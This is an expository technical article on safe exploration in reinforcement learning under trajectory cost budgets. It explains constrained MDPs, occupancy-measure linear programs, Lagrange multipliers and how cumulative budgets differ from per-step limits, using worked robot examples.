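# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning under trajectory-level constraints

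## What does it mean to explore safely under a trajectory budget?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Safe exploration is the problem of limiting the harm those trials do while the agent learns. A common approach assigns a cost to each harmful action and sets a trajectory budget, which caps the total cost between the start of a task and its end. The agent can incur more cost at one moment if it incurs less at another, so this approach suits harms that add up over time, such as wear on a machine or minor collisions.

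### States, actions and returns

The standard vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent observes the state $s$ of its environment and picks an action $a$. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. The new state may be partly random, and the transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include whatever information about the past still matters. The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process, or MDP.

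One of the textbook's examples is an office robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and the robot then has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3.

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a start state to the end of the task produces a trajectory (also called an episode or a rollout), which is the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with each reward multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Suppose the robot starts with a high battery, finds two cans and drops to a low charge, then searches again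 and runs flat. Its rewards are 2 and −3, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return of those two steps is $2 + 0.9 \times (-3) = -0.7$. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

A policy can produce many different trajectories, so theorists judge it by its average return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of a trajectory that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest value when the transition probabilities are unknown.

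### How trial and error does harm

An agent that always took the action it currently rated best might never find a better one, so learning algorithms make it try others. A common rule, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action some small fraction of the time. Another method, R-max, treats untried actions as if they were good. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that neither is designed to avoid danger. In an Atari game, a bad action can at worst lower the score, but it can crash a robot helicopter. More sophisticated exploration can be more dangerous, because an agent that follows one bad plan for many steps can do more damage than one that occasionally acts at random. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions".

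Engineers often work around this problem with manual safeguards. They can program the helicopter to override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post introducing a set of benchmark tasks, describes a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of training, and suggests putting a barrier around it or shutting it down when a person approaches. Such safeguards work when the designers can list everything that might go wrong, but for an agent that runs a power grid, that list is long and probably nobody has a complete one.

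Training in a simulator avoids the harm altogether, and most of the well-known successes came from it. But the simulator has to be accurate enough for the learned behaviour to carry over to the real system. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected simulators to fall short of this most often where agents deal with people or very complex systems, and they expected training in those settings to move into the real world.

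### Why cost is kept apart from reward

The can-collecting robot's reward already includes a penalty for harm, −3 for each rescue. But we can't tell from this penalty alone how often the trained robot will need rescuing. If searching collects enough cans and the battery rarely fails, the best policy is to search even when the battery is low, despite the occasional rescue.

OpenAI's post gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The fine is hard to set, as some invented figures show. Suppose a trip pays 10, reckless driving completes 12 trips a day with 2 collisions, and careful driving completes 8 trips with 0.1 collisions on average. Careful driving earns more only if the fine exceeds $40 / 1.9$, or about 21. A designer who picks 20 gets a reckless car, and if the pay per trip rises to 15, the fine has to exceed about 32. The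 designer must choose the fine before training, but the trip and collision rates are known only afterward. OpenAI proposes choosing an acceptable collision rate instead and letting the algorithm adjust the fine until the car meets it.

Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty does not limit what the agent does during training, even if it happens to produce a safe policy by the end. They note that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense; a budget can express this point directly.

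The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It is an MDP with a cost function $c(s,a) \ge 0$ alongside the reward function $r(s,a)$, and a budget $d$. The problem is to find a policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

This means earning as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average total cost of a trajectory at or below $d$. There can be several cost functions, each with its own budget. For the robot, each rescue would add 1 to the cost and leave the reward unchanged, so the two-step trajectory above would have rewards of 2 and 0 and costs of 0 and 1.

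Discounting can make a budget looser than it appears. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 50 counts as only about 0.6 of a collision, so a discounted budget of 5 can allow more than five collisions. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues use the undiscounted sum over a trajectory of fixed length, so each collision counts in full whenever it happens.

CMDPs come from engineering. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, considered a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and minimised one subject to upper limits on the others. The aim was to compute a good controller, which becomes a linear program when the transition probabilities are known. Its variables are occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Research on safe exploration developed largely separately. In 2016,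 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included it in a short list of practical safety problems and called it arguably the most studied of them. In 2019, Ray and colleagues at OpenAI connected the two fields by proposing constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, though they acknowledged that the field had no agreed way to compare methods. By 2025, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, by Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, described the CMDP as the prevalent formalism.

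Some researchers instead count an agent as safe if it can always get back to where it was. Ray and colleagues reject this as a general definition because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. A more serious criticism of their own proposal is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one makes an agent unsafe just as a badly written reward does. They answer that an agent can learn costs from human judgements, as it can rewards. They also conjecture that a learned cost may transfer better between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. Even so, an agent that stays within its collision budget may still do any amount of damage that the cost function doesn't measure.

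### Three things "safe" can mean

The CMDP defines when a single policy is acceptable. A learning agent uses many policies, perhaps a new one in every episode, and the definition doesn't specify which of them must be acceptable. The literature differs on this point. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can qualify even if it violates the constraints during learning. Kushwaha and colleagues require the constraints to be respected during both learning and deployment.

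At least three requirements go by the name of safety:

- The final policy is safe: the policy that training produces has an expected cost of at most $d$.
- Every training policy is safe: in each episode, the policy that the agent runs has an expected cost of at most $d$.
- Every trajectory is safe: the cost that the agent actually runs up in an episode never exceeds $d$.

A learner can end training with a safe policy after running unsafe ones along the way. Suppose the budget is 5 collisions per trajectory and training lasts 1,000 episodes. For the first 20 episodes, the learner's policies average 30 collisions, six times the budget. It then settles on a policy that averages 4. The average over all of training is $(20 \times 30 + 980 \times 4)/1000 = 4.52$, which is under budget and hides the early violations. Ray and colleagues recommend a measure of this type, the total cost of training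 (here, the number of collisions) divided by the number of steps, and they acknowledge that a long run can "average away" a bad start.

A more careful learner runs policies that cost 4 on average from the first episode to the last, so every training policy is safe on average. But if each trajectory costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1, the average is still 4, and about 100 trajectories during training cost eight times the budget.

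The strictest requirement is that every trajectory the agent runs costs 5 or less. An agent that meets it also meets the requirement on training policies, because an average of numbers no greater than 5 is also no greater than 5. Its final policy is safe too if it is one of the policies the agent ran, but it may not be. In the setting of *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022), the agent first explores without any reward under one cost limit, then computes a policy for a reward and a cost limit that it receives later, so safe exploration alone does not guarantee that this policy is safe.

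The list combines two choices, when the limit applies and whether it applies to averages or to individual runs. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat the second choice as a difference between problems, one requiring the expected cumulative cost to stay within the threshold and the other requiring the cumulative cost itself to do so with probability one. On the first choice, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, require $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ for every episode $n$, where $J_c(\pi_n)$ is the expected cost of the policy run in that episode. They tolerate poor reward during learning as long as this condition holds.

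The right requirement depends on the harm. If cost represents wear on a gearbox, limiting the average is sensible. If a trajectory with a cost of 40 means that someone is injured, limiting the average is not enough, because nine trajectories with zero cost lower the average without undoing the injury.

### Why every guarantee needs prior knowledge

Safety during training requires even the agent's first policy to comply with the trajectory budget. If only the final policy has to be safe, the agent can make mistakes while learning it.

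An agent with no prior information may be unable to explore safely even in a very small problem. Suppose it must press one of two buttons, one with a cost of 10 and the other with a cost of 0, and its expected cost must not exceed a budget of 4. If it presses the left button with probability $q$, its expected cost is $10q$ when the left button is the costly one and $10(1-q)$ when the right one is. The larger of these is at least 5 for every $q$, so no initial policy stays within budget in both cases. A single press would reveal which button is costly, but the budget applies to that press too.

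Richer settings have the same problem. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) studies a control problem with linear dynamics and finds that, without prior knowledge, no first action is safe for all the dynamics the agent might face. *DOPE* (2021) presents an algorithm for CMDPs with unknown transition probabilities and concludes that designers must give the agent a safe policy because it cannot tell which policies are safe.

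That starting policy is the most common form of prior knowledge, and it usually comes with a safety margin, a known amount by which its expected cost falls below the budget. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that much of the work on zero violation relies on both this margin and a cap on how much harm a single step can do. For example, suppose the budget is 5, the starting policy has an expected cost of 3, and no trajectory can cost more than 50. An agent that runs an untested policy with probability $q$, and the starting policy otherwise, has an expected cost of at most $3(1-q) + 50q$. This stays within the budget as long as $q$ is no more than $2/47$, or about one episode in 24. The agent can therefore experiment from the start, however bad the untested policy is. But this guarantee covers only the average cost, and an experimental episode may still cost 50.

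Smoothness also helps. If similar actions in similar states have similar costs, and the designers know how fast the cost can change, then each trial limits what its neighbours can cost. For example, if the cost can change by at most 2 per unit of distance and an action cost 1, anything within half a unit of it costs at most 2. The agent can work outwards from what it has tried, but it still needs a safe starting point.

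A rough model can supply that place. Wendl and colleagues start from a set of plausible models of the environment, which might come from recorded data or from a simulator with a known error bound. They assume that some cautious policy meets the budget in every one of these models, and that the dynamics, rewards and costs are smooth. Their guarantee holds with high probability.

The study of the linear quadratic regulator notes that assuming a safe initial controller amounts, apart from terms that vanish, to assuming that some safe controller can be identified, and that safe learning is clearly impossible otherwise. In practice, designers often have this knowledge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and needs very little prior knowledge to choose a book about tigers over buying a tiger. For a machine, demonstrations can be a similarly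 safe source of information. García and Fernández recount that the winner of a 2009 helicopter control competition began its search from neural networks that copied error-free teachers, and so avoided many of the crashes that a random start would have caused. If the teacher is less safe than the designers believe, or the simulator's error is larger than its stated bound, the proof is still valid but the guarantee no longer applies to the machine.

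## How does an occupancy measure turn a trajectory budget into a linear constraint?

Many algorithms for learning under a budget build on Altman's linear program, which finds the best policy when the designer knows the transition probabilities. Expected cost is a weighted sum of the visit frequencies that make up an occupancy measure. It is a more complicated function of the policy, because early choices affect which choices arise later.

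### A robot at a fork

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork. It can take a detour, for a reward of 6 and a cost of 0, or enter a hazard zone. Inside the zone it can go fast, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or slowly, for a reward of 9 and a cost of 2. There is no discounting, and the expected cost of a trajectory must not exceed a budget of 1.

If the robot does the same thing every time, only the detour is within budget, and it earns 6. But the budget applies to the average, so the robot can enter the zone on some trajectories and take the detour on others. The problem is to find the best mixture.

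### Counting visits

For a task of $H$ steps, the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ lists the probability of each state-action pair at each step:

$$\mu_t(s,a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a), \qquad t = 0, \dots, H-1 .$$

Suppose the robot enters the zone with probability 0.4 and, once inside, goes fast a quarter of the time. Its occupancy measure is 0.6 for the detour, 0.4 for entering, 0.1 for going fast and 0.3 for going slowly. The expected cost is $0.1 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1$, which equals the budget, and the expected reward is $0.6 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 9 = 7.3$.

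The same calculation works for every policy, as Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, show in a short proof. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_t \sum_{s,a} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)\, c(s,a) = \sum_{t,s,a} \mu_t(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is an inner product, the sum of each entry of $\mu$ times the matching cost. Since the costs are fixed, requiring this sum to be at most $d$ gives a linear inequality in $\mu$. Replacing $c$ with $r$ in the sum gives the expected reward.

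A discounted task may never end, so its occupancy measure adds up the visits over all time, with less weight on later ones:

$$\mu(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The derivation is the same, and the expected discounted cost is $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. The entries of $\mu$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Some works, such as *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024), multiply the measure by $1-\gamma$ so that it adds up to 1. The budget must then be multiplied by the same factor, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a budget of 5 becomes 0.05.

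A single discounted occupancy measure can be used for both reward and cost only if they have the same discount factor. Wachi and colleagues set the same condition for adding the reward and cost values, a step the Lagrangian method relies on.

### Which measures can a policy produce?

Not every table of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure, because the agent must arrive in a state as often as it acts there. For example, the robot can't go slowly through the zone on half its trajectories if it enters the zone on only a tenth of them.

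For a finite task, this gives one equation for each state and step. With $p_0(s)$ as the probability of starting in state $s$,

$$\sum_a \mu_0(s,a) = p_0(s), \qquad \sum_a \mu_{t+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu_t(s,a).$$

For the discounted case, Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives the corresponding equations by separating the first step from the rest. A visit to $s'$ either happens at the start or comes one step after a visit to some pair $(s,a)$, and that extra step of delay contributes a factor of $\gamma$. So for every state $s'$,

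$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a).$$

These are the flow equations. Every policy's measure satisfies them, including the measure of a policy that bases its choices on the whole history of the trajectory. The converse also holds: any nonnegative solution is the measure of some policy. To find that policy, divide the frequency of each action by the total for its state:

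$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)} .$$

If the total is zero, the agent never visits the state, so the policy there can be anything. In the example, the frequencies 0.1 and 0.3 inside the zone give a probability of $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$ for going fast.

It remains to check that the recovered policy really produces $\mu$. Write $m(s)$ for the total $\sum_a \mu(s,a)$, so that $\mu(s,a) = m(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. The discounted flow equations become

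$$m(s') = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_s m(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s,a).$$

With $\pi$ fixed and $\gamma$ below 1, this linear system has exactly one solution. The recovered policy's state frequencies also solve it, so they equal $m$, and the two measures are equal.

The policy recovered from an occupancy measure is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state and not on the time or the history. If we recover a stationary policy from the measure of the best policy of any kind, the new policy has the same measure, and therefore the same expected reward and expected cost. So in a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, a stationary policy can do as well as any other, provided that it may randomise. In a finite task, the action probabilities may also have to depend on the step, because the measure has separate entries for each step.

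### The linear program

For the discounted problem, the designer solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d, \\
& \sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s' ,
\end{aligned}$$

and reads the policy off the solution. Each further budget adds one more inequality. The finite-horizon program has the same form, with a variable for each state, action and step.

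For the robot, let $u$, $f$ and $w$ be the frequencies of the detour, the fast route and the slow route. The flow equations reduce to $u + f + w = 1$, and the program is to maximise $6u + 10f + 9w$ subject to $4f + 2w \le 1$. Substituting $u = 1 - f - w$ turns the reward into $6 + 4f + 3w$. Compared with the detour, the fast route adds 4 reward and 4 cost, or 1 reward per unit of cost. The slow route adds 3 reward and 2 cost, or 1.5 reward per unit of cost. The robot should therefore use the whole budget on the slow route, which gives $w = 1/2$ and $f = 0$. It takes the slow route through the zone half the time and the detour otherwise, earning $6 + 3/2 = 7.5$ on average.

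The geometry explains why the answer is a mixture. Without a budget, the possible measures form a triangle whose corners are the three deterministic plans. The budget cuts across this triangle and leaves a smaller one. One of its corners is the detour, which earns 6. The other two are new mixtures. Going slowly half the time and taking the detour otherwise earns 7.5, while going fast a quarter of the time and taking the detour otherwise earns 7. A linear function on a polygon always reaches its maximum at a corner, and here the best corner is the slow mixture, which the budget created. Larger problems have the same structure in more dimensions. The measures that satisfy the flow equations form a polytope, and Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, recall that its corners are the measures of the deterministic stationary policies.

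### Why the policy's own parameters are awkward

The set of measures within budget is convex, so any average of two of them is also a possible measure within budget. But averaging the parameters of two policies within budget can produce a policy that exceeds it. Let $x$ be the probability that the robot enters the zone and $y$ the probability that it goes fast once inside. Its expected cost is $x(2 + 2y)$. The policies $x = 1/2$, $y = 0$ and $x = 1/4$, $y = 1$ both have an expected cost of 1. Averaging their parameters gives $x = 3/8$, $y = 1/2$, which has an expected cost of 1.125 and is over budget.

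The product $xy$ causes the problem. Averaging the parameters gives equal weight to both policies' behaviour inside the zone, even though the faster policy goes there half as often. Averaging the two occupancy measures gives $f = 1/8$ and $w = 1/4$, and the cost stays at 1. The policy for this averaged measure enters the zone with probability $3/8$, as the policy with averaged parameters does, but it goes fast there only a third of the time.

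The reward, $6 + 3x + xy$, contains the same product and is not concave. Grand-Clément notes that with more steps, the return involves products of more action probabilities. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, use a small example to prove that a constrained problem can have both a non-concave objective and a non-convex feasible set. In general, an algorithm that searches such a space by small improvements can get stuck at a policy that is only locally best, whereas any local optimum of a linear program is also a global one.

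### How much randomness the optimum needs

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, and backward induction finds it in a finite task by working out the best action at the last step, then at the one before, and so on. Efroni and colleagues point out that this can fail under a budget. In the example, backward induction would choose to go fast inside the zone, since 10 is more than 9, before it considered the fork. But the right action there depends on the budget for the whole trajectory. The robot should go slowly with a budget of 1 and fast with a budget of 4.

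Only a little randomness is necessary, though. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove that with $K$ budgets some optimal stationary policy uses at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic one. For a finite problem, this follows from counting the nonzero variables at a corner of the feasible set. There are no more of them than the program has constraints, excluding the nonnegativity constraints. With $S$ states there are $S$ flow equations and $K$ budgets, so at most $S + K$ variables are nonzero. If the agent visits every state, each state has at least one nonzero variable, which leaves at most $K$ for extra actions. With a single budget, the policy therefore randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

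The agent can also randomize just once, before it sets out. Denardo and colleagues show that an optimal policy can be a random choice among at most $K+1$ deterministic stationary policies, ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state. The robot would choose at random between "take the detour" and "enter and go slowly".

Randomising may still be hard to accept. Grand-Clément gives the example of healthcare, where the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments, and asks how one would explain to practitioners that a random number generator makes part of the decision. Insisting on a deterministic policy gives up some reward, since the robot would have to take the detour every time and earn 6 instead of 7.5.

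### The multiplier as the price of cost

Another way to handle the budget is to charge the agent for its cost. Choose a price $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximise the Lagrangian

$$L(\mu,\lambda) = \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a) - \lambda\Big(\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a) - d\Big)$$

over all measures that satisfy the flow equations, whether or not they meet the budget. For a fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$, plus a constant $\lambda d$.

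Let $g(\lambda)$ be the maximum of the Lagrangian. For any policy within budget, the term after the minus sign is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the reward. Each multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ therefore gives an upper bound $g(\lambda)$ on the best reward within budget, and the tightest bound is the smallest value of $g$. For linear programs, this value equals the constrained optimum, a property called strong duality. Strong duality also holds when the problem is stated in terms of policies, even though that problem is not convex, because policies and occupancy measures yield the same combinations of reward and cost.

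For the robot, the three plans give

$$g(\lambda) = \lambda + \max(6,\ 9 - 2\lambda,\ 10 - 4\lambda).$$

This is 10 at $\lambda = 0$, 8.5 at $\lambda = 0.5$, 7.5 at $\lambda = 1.5$ and 8 at $\lambda = 2$. The minimum, at $\lambda = 1.5$, matches the reward from the linear program.

The optimal multiplier, $\lambda^*$, tells the designer what a larger budget would be worth. Let $v(d)$ be the best reward under budget $d$, and take any policy whose expected cost is at most some other budget $d'$. Its Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ is at most $g(\lambda^*) = v(d)$, so its reward is at most $v(d) + \lambda^*(d' - d)$. The best reward under $d'$ therefore obeys

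$$v(d') \le v(d) + \lambda^*(d' - d).$$

Ding and colleagues use this argument to show that the multiplier is a slope of the optimal reward as the budget changes. In the example, raising the budget from 1 to 1.2 raises the reward from 7.5 to 7.8, a slope of 1.5. The slope stays the same until the budget reaches 2, when the robot can go slowly every time. After that, extra budget only lets the robot switch from slow to fast, which adds 1 to the reward but uses 2 units of budget, so the slope drops to 0.5. Above a budget of 4, the slope is zero.

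A known safe policy also gives an upper bound on $\lambda^*$. Ding and colleagues show that if a policy's expected cost is below the budget by a margin $\xi$, then $\lambda^*$ is at most the difference between the optimal reward and that policy's reward, divided by $\xi$. The bound therefore grows as the margin shrinks. For the robot, the detour has a margin of 1 and earns 1.5 less reward than the optimum, so the bound is 1.5, which is the exact value of $\lambda^*$.

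The multiplier plays the same role as the fine in the self-driving car example, and adjusting that fine, as OpenAI proposes, amounts to a search for $\lambda^*$. But the right fine may not be enough to identify the right policy. These are the robot's plans at $\lambda = 1.5$:

| Plan | Reward | Cost | Reward − 1.5 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Enter, go slowly | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Enter, go fast | 10 | 4 | 4 |

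At this value of the Lagrange multiplier, the detour and the slow route are equally good, and so is every mixture of them, including going slowly every time, which uses twice the budget. A slightly lower multiplier makes the robot enter on every trajectory, and a slightly higher one makes it always take the detour. To find the half-and-half policy, the designer has to use the budget again. When the optimal multiplier is positive, the optimal policy uses exactly the full budget, so $2w = 1$ and $w = 1/2$.

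Such ties are common. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that for any fixed multiplier the problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. So if every optimal policy of the constrained problem randomises, there must be a tie at $\lambda^*$.

They give an extreme case in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third. At the optimal multipliers, all three regions are worth the same, so every policy is optimal for the Lagrangian and the multipliers don't help the agent choose among them. If an algorithm keeps adjusting the multipliers, the agent switches from one wrong policy to another, although the fraction of time it spends in each region meets the requirements in the long run. Averaging the policies recovers the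 optimum, but if each one is a neural network, the designer may have to store all of them. Deep reinforcement learning methods that update a multiplier during training have the same problem.

### Where the method strains

The most obvious limit is the size of the program. It has a variable for every state-action pair, or for every pair at every step in a finite task. Dividing the angle of each of a robot arm's six joints into 100 intervals gives $10^{12}$ states, before counting speeds. Efroni and colleagues expect the program to require too much computation to be practical for large state spaces. Ding and colleagues instead search over policies directly, and show that this can work even though the problem is then not convex. Their method adjusts the policy and the multiplier together by gradient steps. With exact gradients and a separate parameter for each state-action pair, the lost reward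 and the overspending, each averaged over $T$ updates, shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

The program also depends on the transition probabilities, which appear in the flow equations. If they are wrong, the designer optimises over the wrong set of measures. Suppose one detour in ten actually leads into the hazard zone, where the robot goes slowly. The policy that looked optimal now has an expected cost of $0.5 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 2 = 1.1$, which is over budget. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, point out that overestimating the cost of each action to allow for noisy cost measurements does not solve this, because the agent may visit high-cost states more often than its model predicts. Learners that must stay within budget from the start therefore add a further allowance for errors in the estimated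 transition probabilities.

In problems that measure average reward per step over an unlimited time, the occupancy measure is the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair. The flow equations require only that arrivals balance departures and that the fractions add up to 1, so the starting state drops out. This does no harm if the problem is unichain, which means that under every deterministic stationary policy there is just one set of states that the agent keeps returning to, because the agent ends up in that set wherever it starts. In multichain problems, the agent's starting state and early actions can determine where it spends the rest of the time.

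Suppose a robot starts in a workshop, where each step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 2. It can move to a storeroom, where both are zero, but it can never return. The average cost per step must be at most 1. In the linear program's optimal solution, the robot spends half its time in the workshop, for an average reward of 0.5. But the robot can leave only once, so leaving has a long-run frequency of zero, and the policy read off the solution keeps it in the workshop forever, at an average cost of 2 per step, twice the budget.

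No other stationary policy works. If the robot leaves with a fixed positive probability at each step, it will eventually leave, and its long-run reward is zero. It could toss a coin at the start and either stay forever or leave at once, which gives an average reward of 0.5 and an average cost of 1, but then it has to remember the toss. In the discounted version, a stationary policy can split the discounted time equally. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it does this by leaving with a probability of about 0.01 per step. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this probability shrinks to zero.

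Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020) study this mismatch between solutions and stationary policies in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*. They restore the match by searching only certain classes of stationary policies and adding constraints to the linear program. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) uses non-stationary policies instead. It takes a linear program due to Hordijk and Kallenberg, with extra variables that connect the starting state to the long-run frequencies, and builds a policy that follows one rule at first and then randomly switches to another.

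## How does a trajectory budget differ from a limit on every step?

A trajectory budget caps a sum over the whole trajectory, while many safety rules cap each step separately, as a speed limit does. A driver who spends an hour at half the speed limit may not drive at twice the limit for the next hour. Researchers use "safe exploration" for both kinds of rule, although a policy can meet either one while breaking the other.

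### Limits on single steps

Wachi and colleagues distinguish several per-step constraints. The mildest limits the average cost at each time:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)] \le \xi_t \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is the threshold for step $t$. The average runs over all the trajectories that the policy may produce, so some of them can exceed $\xi_t$ at step $t$ if others stay below it. A stricter version removes the averaging:

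$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Under this constraint, the agent must never take a step whose cost exceeds $\xi$. Researchers have used it for planetary exploration and medical treatment. The threshold can change over time, as when a car turns onto a road with a lower speed limit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies this case and assumes that the agent learns each threshold only on reaching that step. Some works define the constraint by states instead of costs. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), for example, replaces the cumulative constraint with the requirement that the agent stay out of violating states at every step.

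Both versions of the per-step limit are linear in the occupancy measure. The averaged version gives one inequality for each step, $\sum_{s,a}\mu_t(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le \xi_t$, whereas a budget gives a single inequality for the whole trajectory. The stricter version sets $\mu_t(s,a) = 0$ for every state-action pair whose cost exceeds the limit. This removes those actions from the problem, as well as any that might lead to a state with no permitted action. The result is an ordinary MDP, so backward induction works again and some optimal policy is deterministic.

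At the fork from the previous section, the robot can take a zero-cost detour or enter a hazard zone, where going fast costs 4 and going slowly costs 2. A per-step limit of 2 rules out only the fast route. The robot then goes slowly every time and earns 9, with no need to randomise.

### What a budget lets the agent trade

An expected-cost budget allows more kinds of trade-offs than any other constraint discussed here. The agent can shift cost between time steps, act carefully in one state and carelessly in another, or exceed the budget on one trajectory if it stays far enough below it on others.

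| Constraint | Trade between moments | Trade between states | Trade between trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total at most $d$ | yes | yes | yes |
| Total at most $d$ with probability one | yes | yes | no |
| Expected cost at each step at most $\xi_t$ | no | yes | yes |
| Cost at each step at most $\xi$ with probability one | no | no | no |

Suppose a robot's task lasts 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25, a typical threshold for the Safety Gymnasium benchmark (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025, *SB-TRPO*). The robot's goal lies behind a hazard that takes 25 steps to cross, and each of those steps costs 1. The robot can cross once and stay within budget. If the designer instead spreads the budget evenly, each step has a limit of 0.025, and the robot can never cross. Since every step here costs either 0 or 1, any limit below 1 that must hold with probability one has the same effect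 as a limit of zero.

The averaged per-step limit, by contrast, can be met by a robot that crosses the hazard on every trajectory, provided it varies the timing. If the task is divided into 40 slots of 25 steps and the robot picks a slot at random for its crossing, it has a $1/40$ chance of being inside the hazard at any given step. The expected cost of every step is then 0.025, exactly the limit. If the robot always crossed in the first slot, it would exceed the limit fortyfold during those steps, although the total cost would be the same. An averaged limit is therefore a poor safeguard against a single harmful step. It is better suited to many machines that run at once and share a resource with limited capacity at any moment, such as a power supply.

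### Neither constraint implies the other

At the fork, a per-step limit of 2 allows the agent to take the slow route on every trajectory, but the expected cost is then 2, which exceeds a trajectory budget of 1. The hazard crossing meets that budget but breaks the per-step limit.

*MDPO* (2026), which trains policies under both kinds of constraint, describes the two sets of safe policies as partly overlapping in general. The per-step set lies wholly inside the other if its limit is low enough. When no step costs more than $\xi$, a discounted trajectory costs at most

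$$\xi\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{\xi}{1-\gamma},$$

so any limit $\xi \le (1-\gamma)d$ guarantees the budget. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 25$, this means 0.25 per step. Without discounting, a task of $H$ steps needs $\xi \le d/H$, which is the 0.025 of the example. This guarantee is expensive if the agent has good reasons to concentrate its costs in a few steps.

*MDPO* also turns a per-step limit into a cumulative one, by counting only the amount by which each step's cost exceeds the highest cost so far. If four steps cost 1, 3, 2 and 4, the counted amounts are 1, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to the highest cost, 4. An algorithm for cumulative costs can then limit the cost of the worst step, as long as the state records the highest cost so far.

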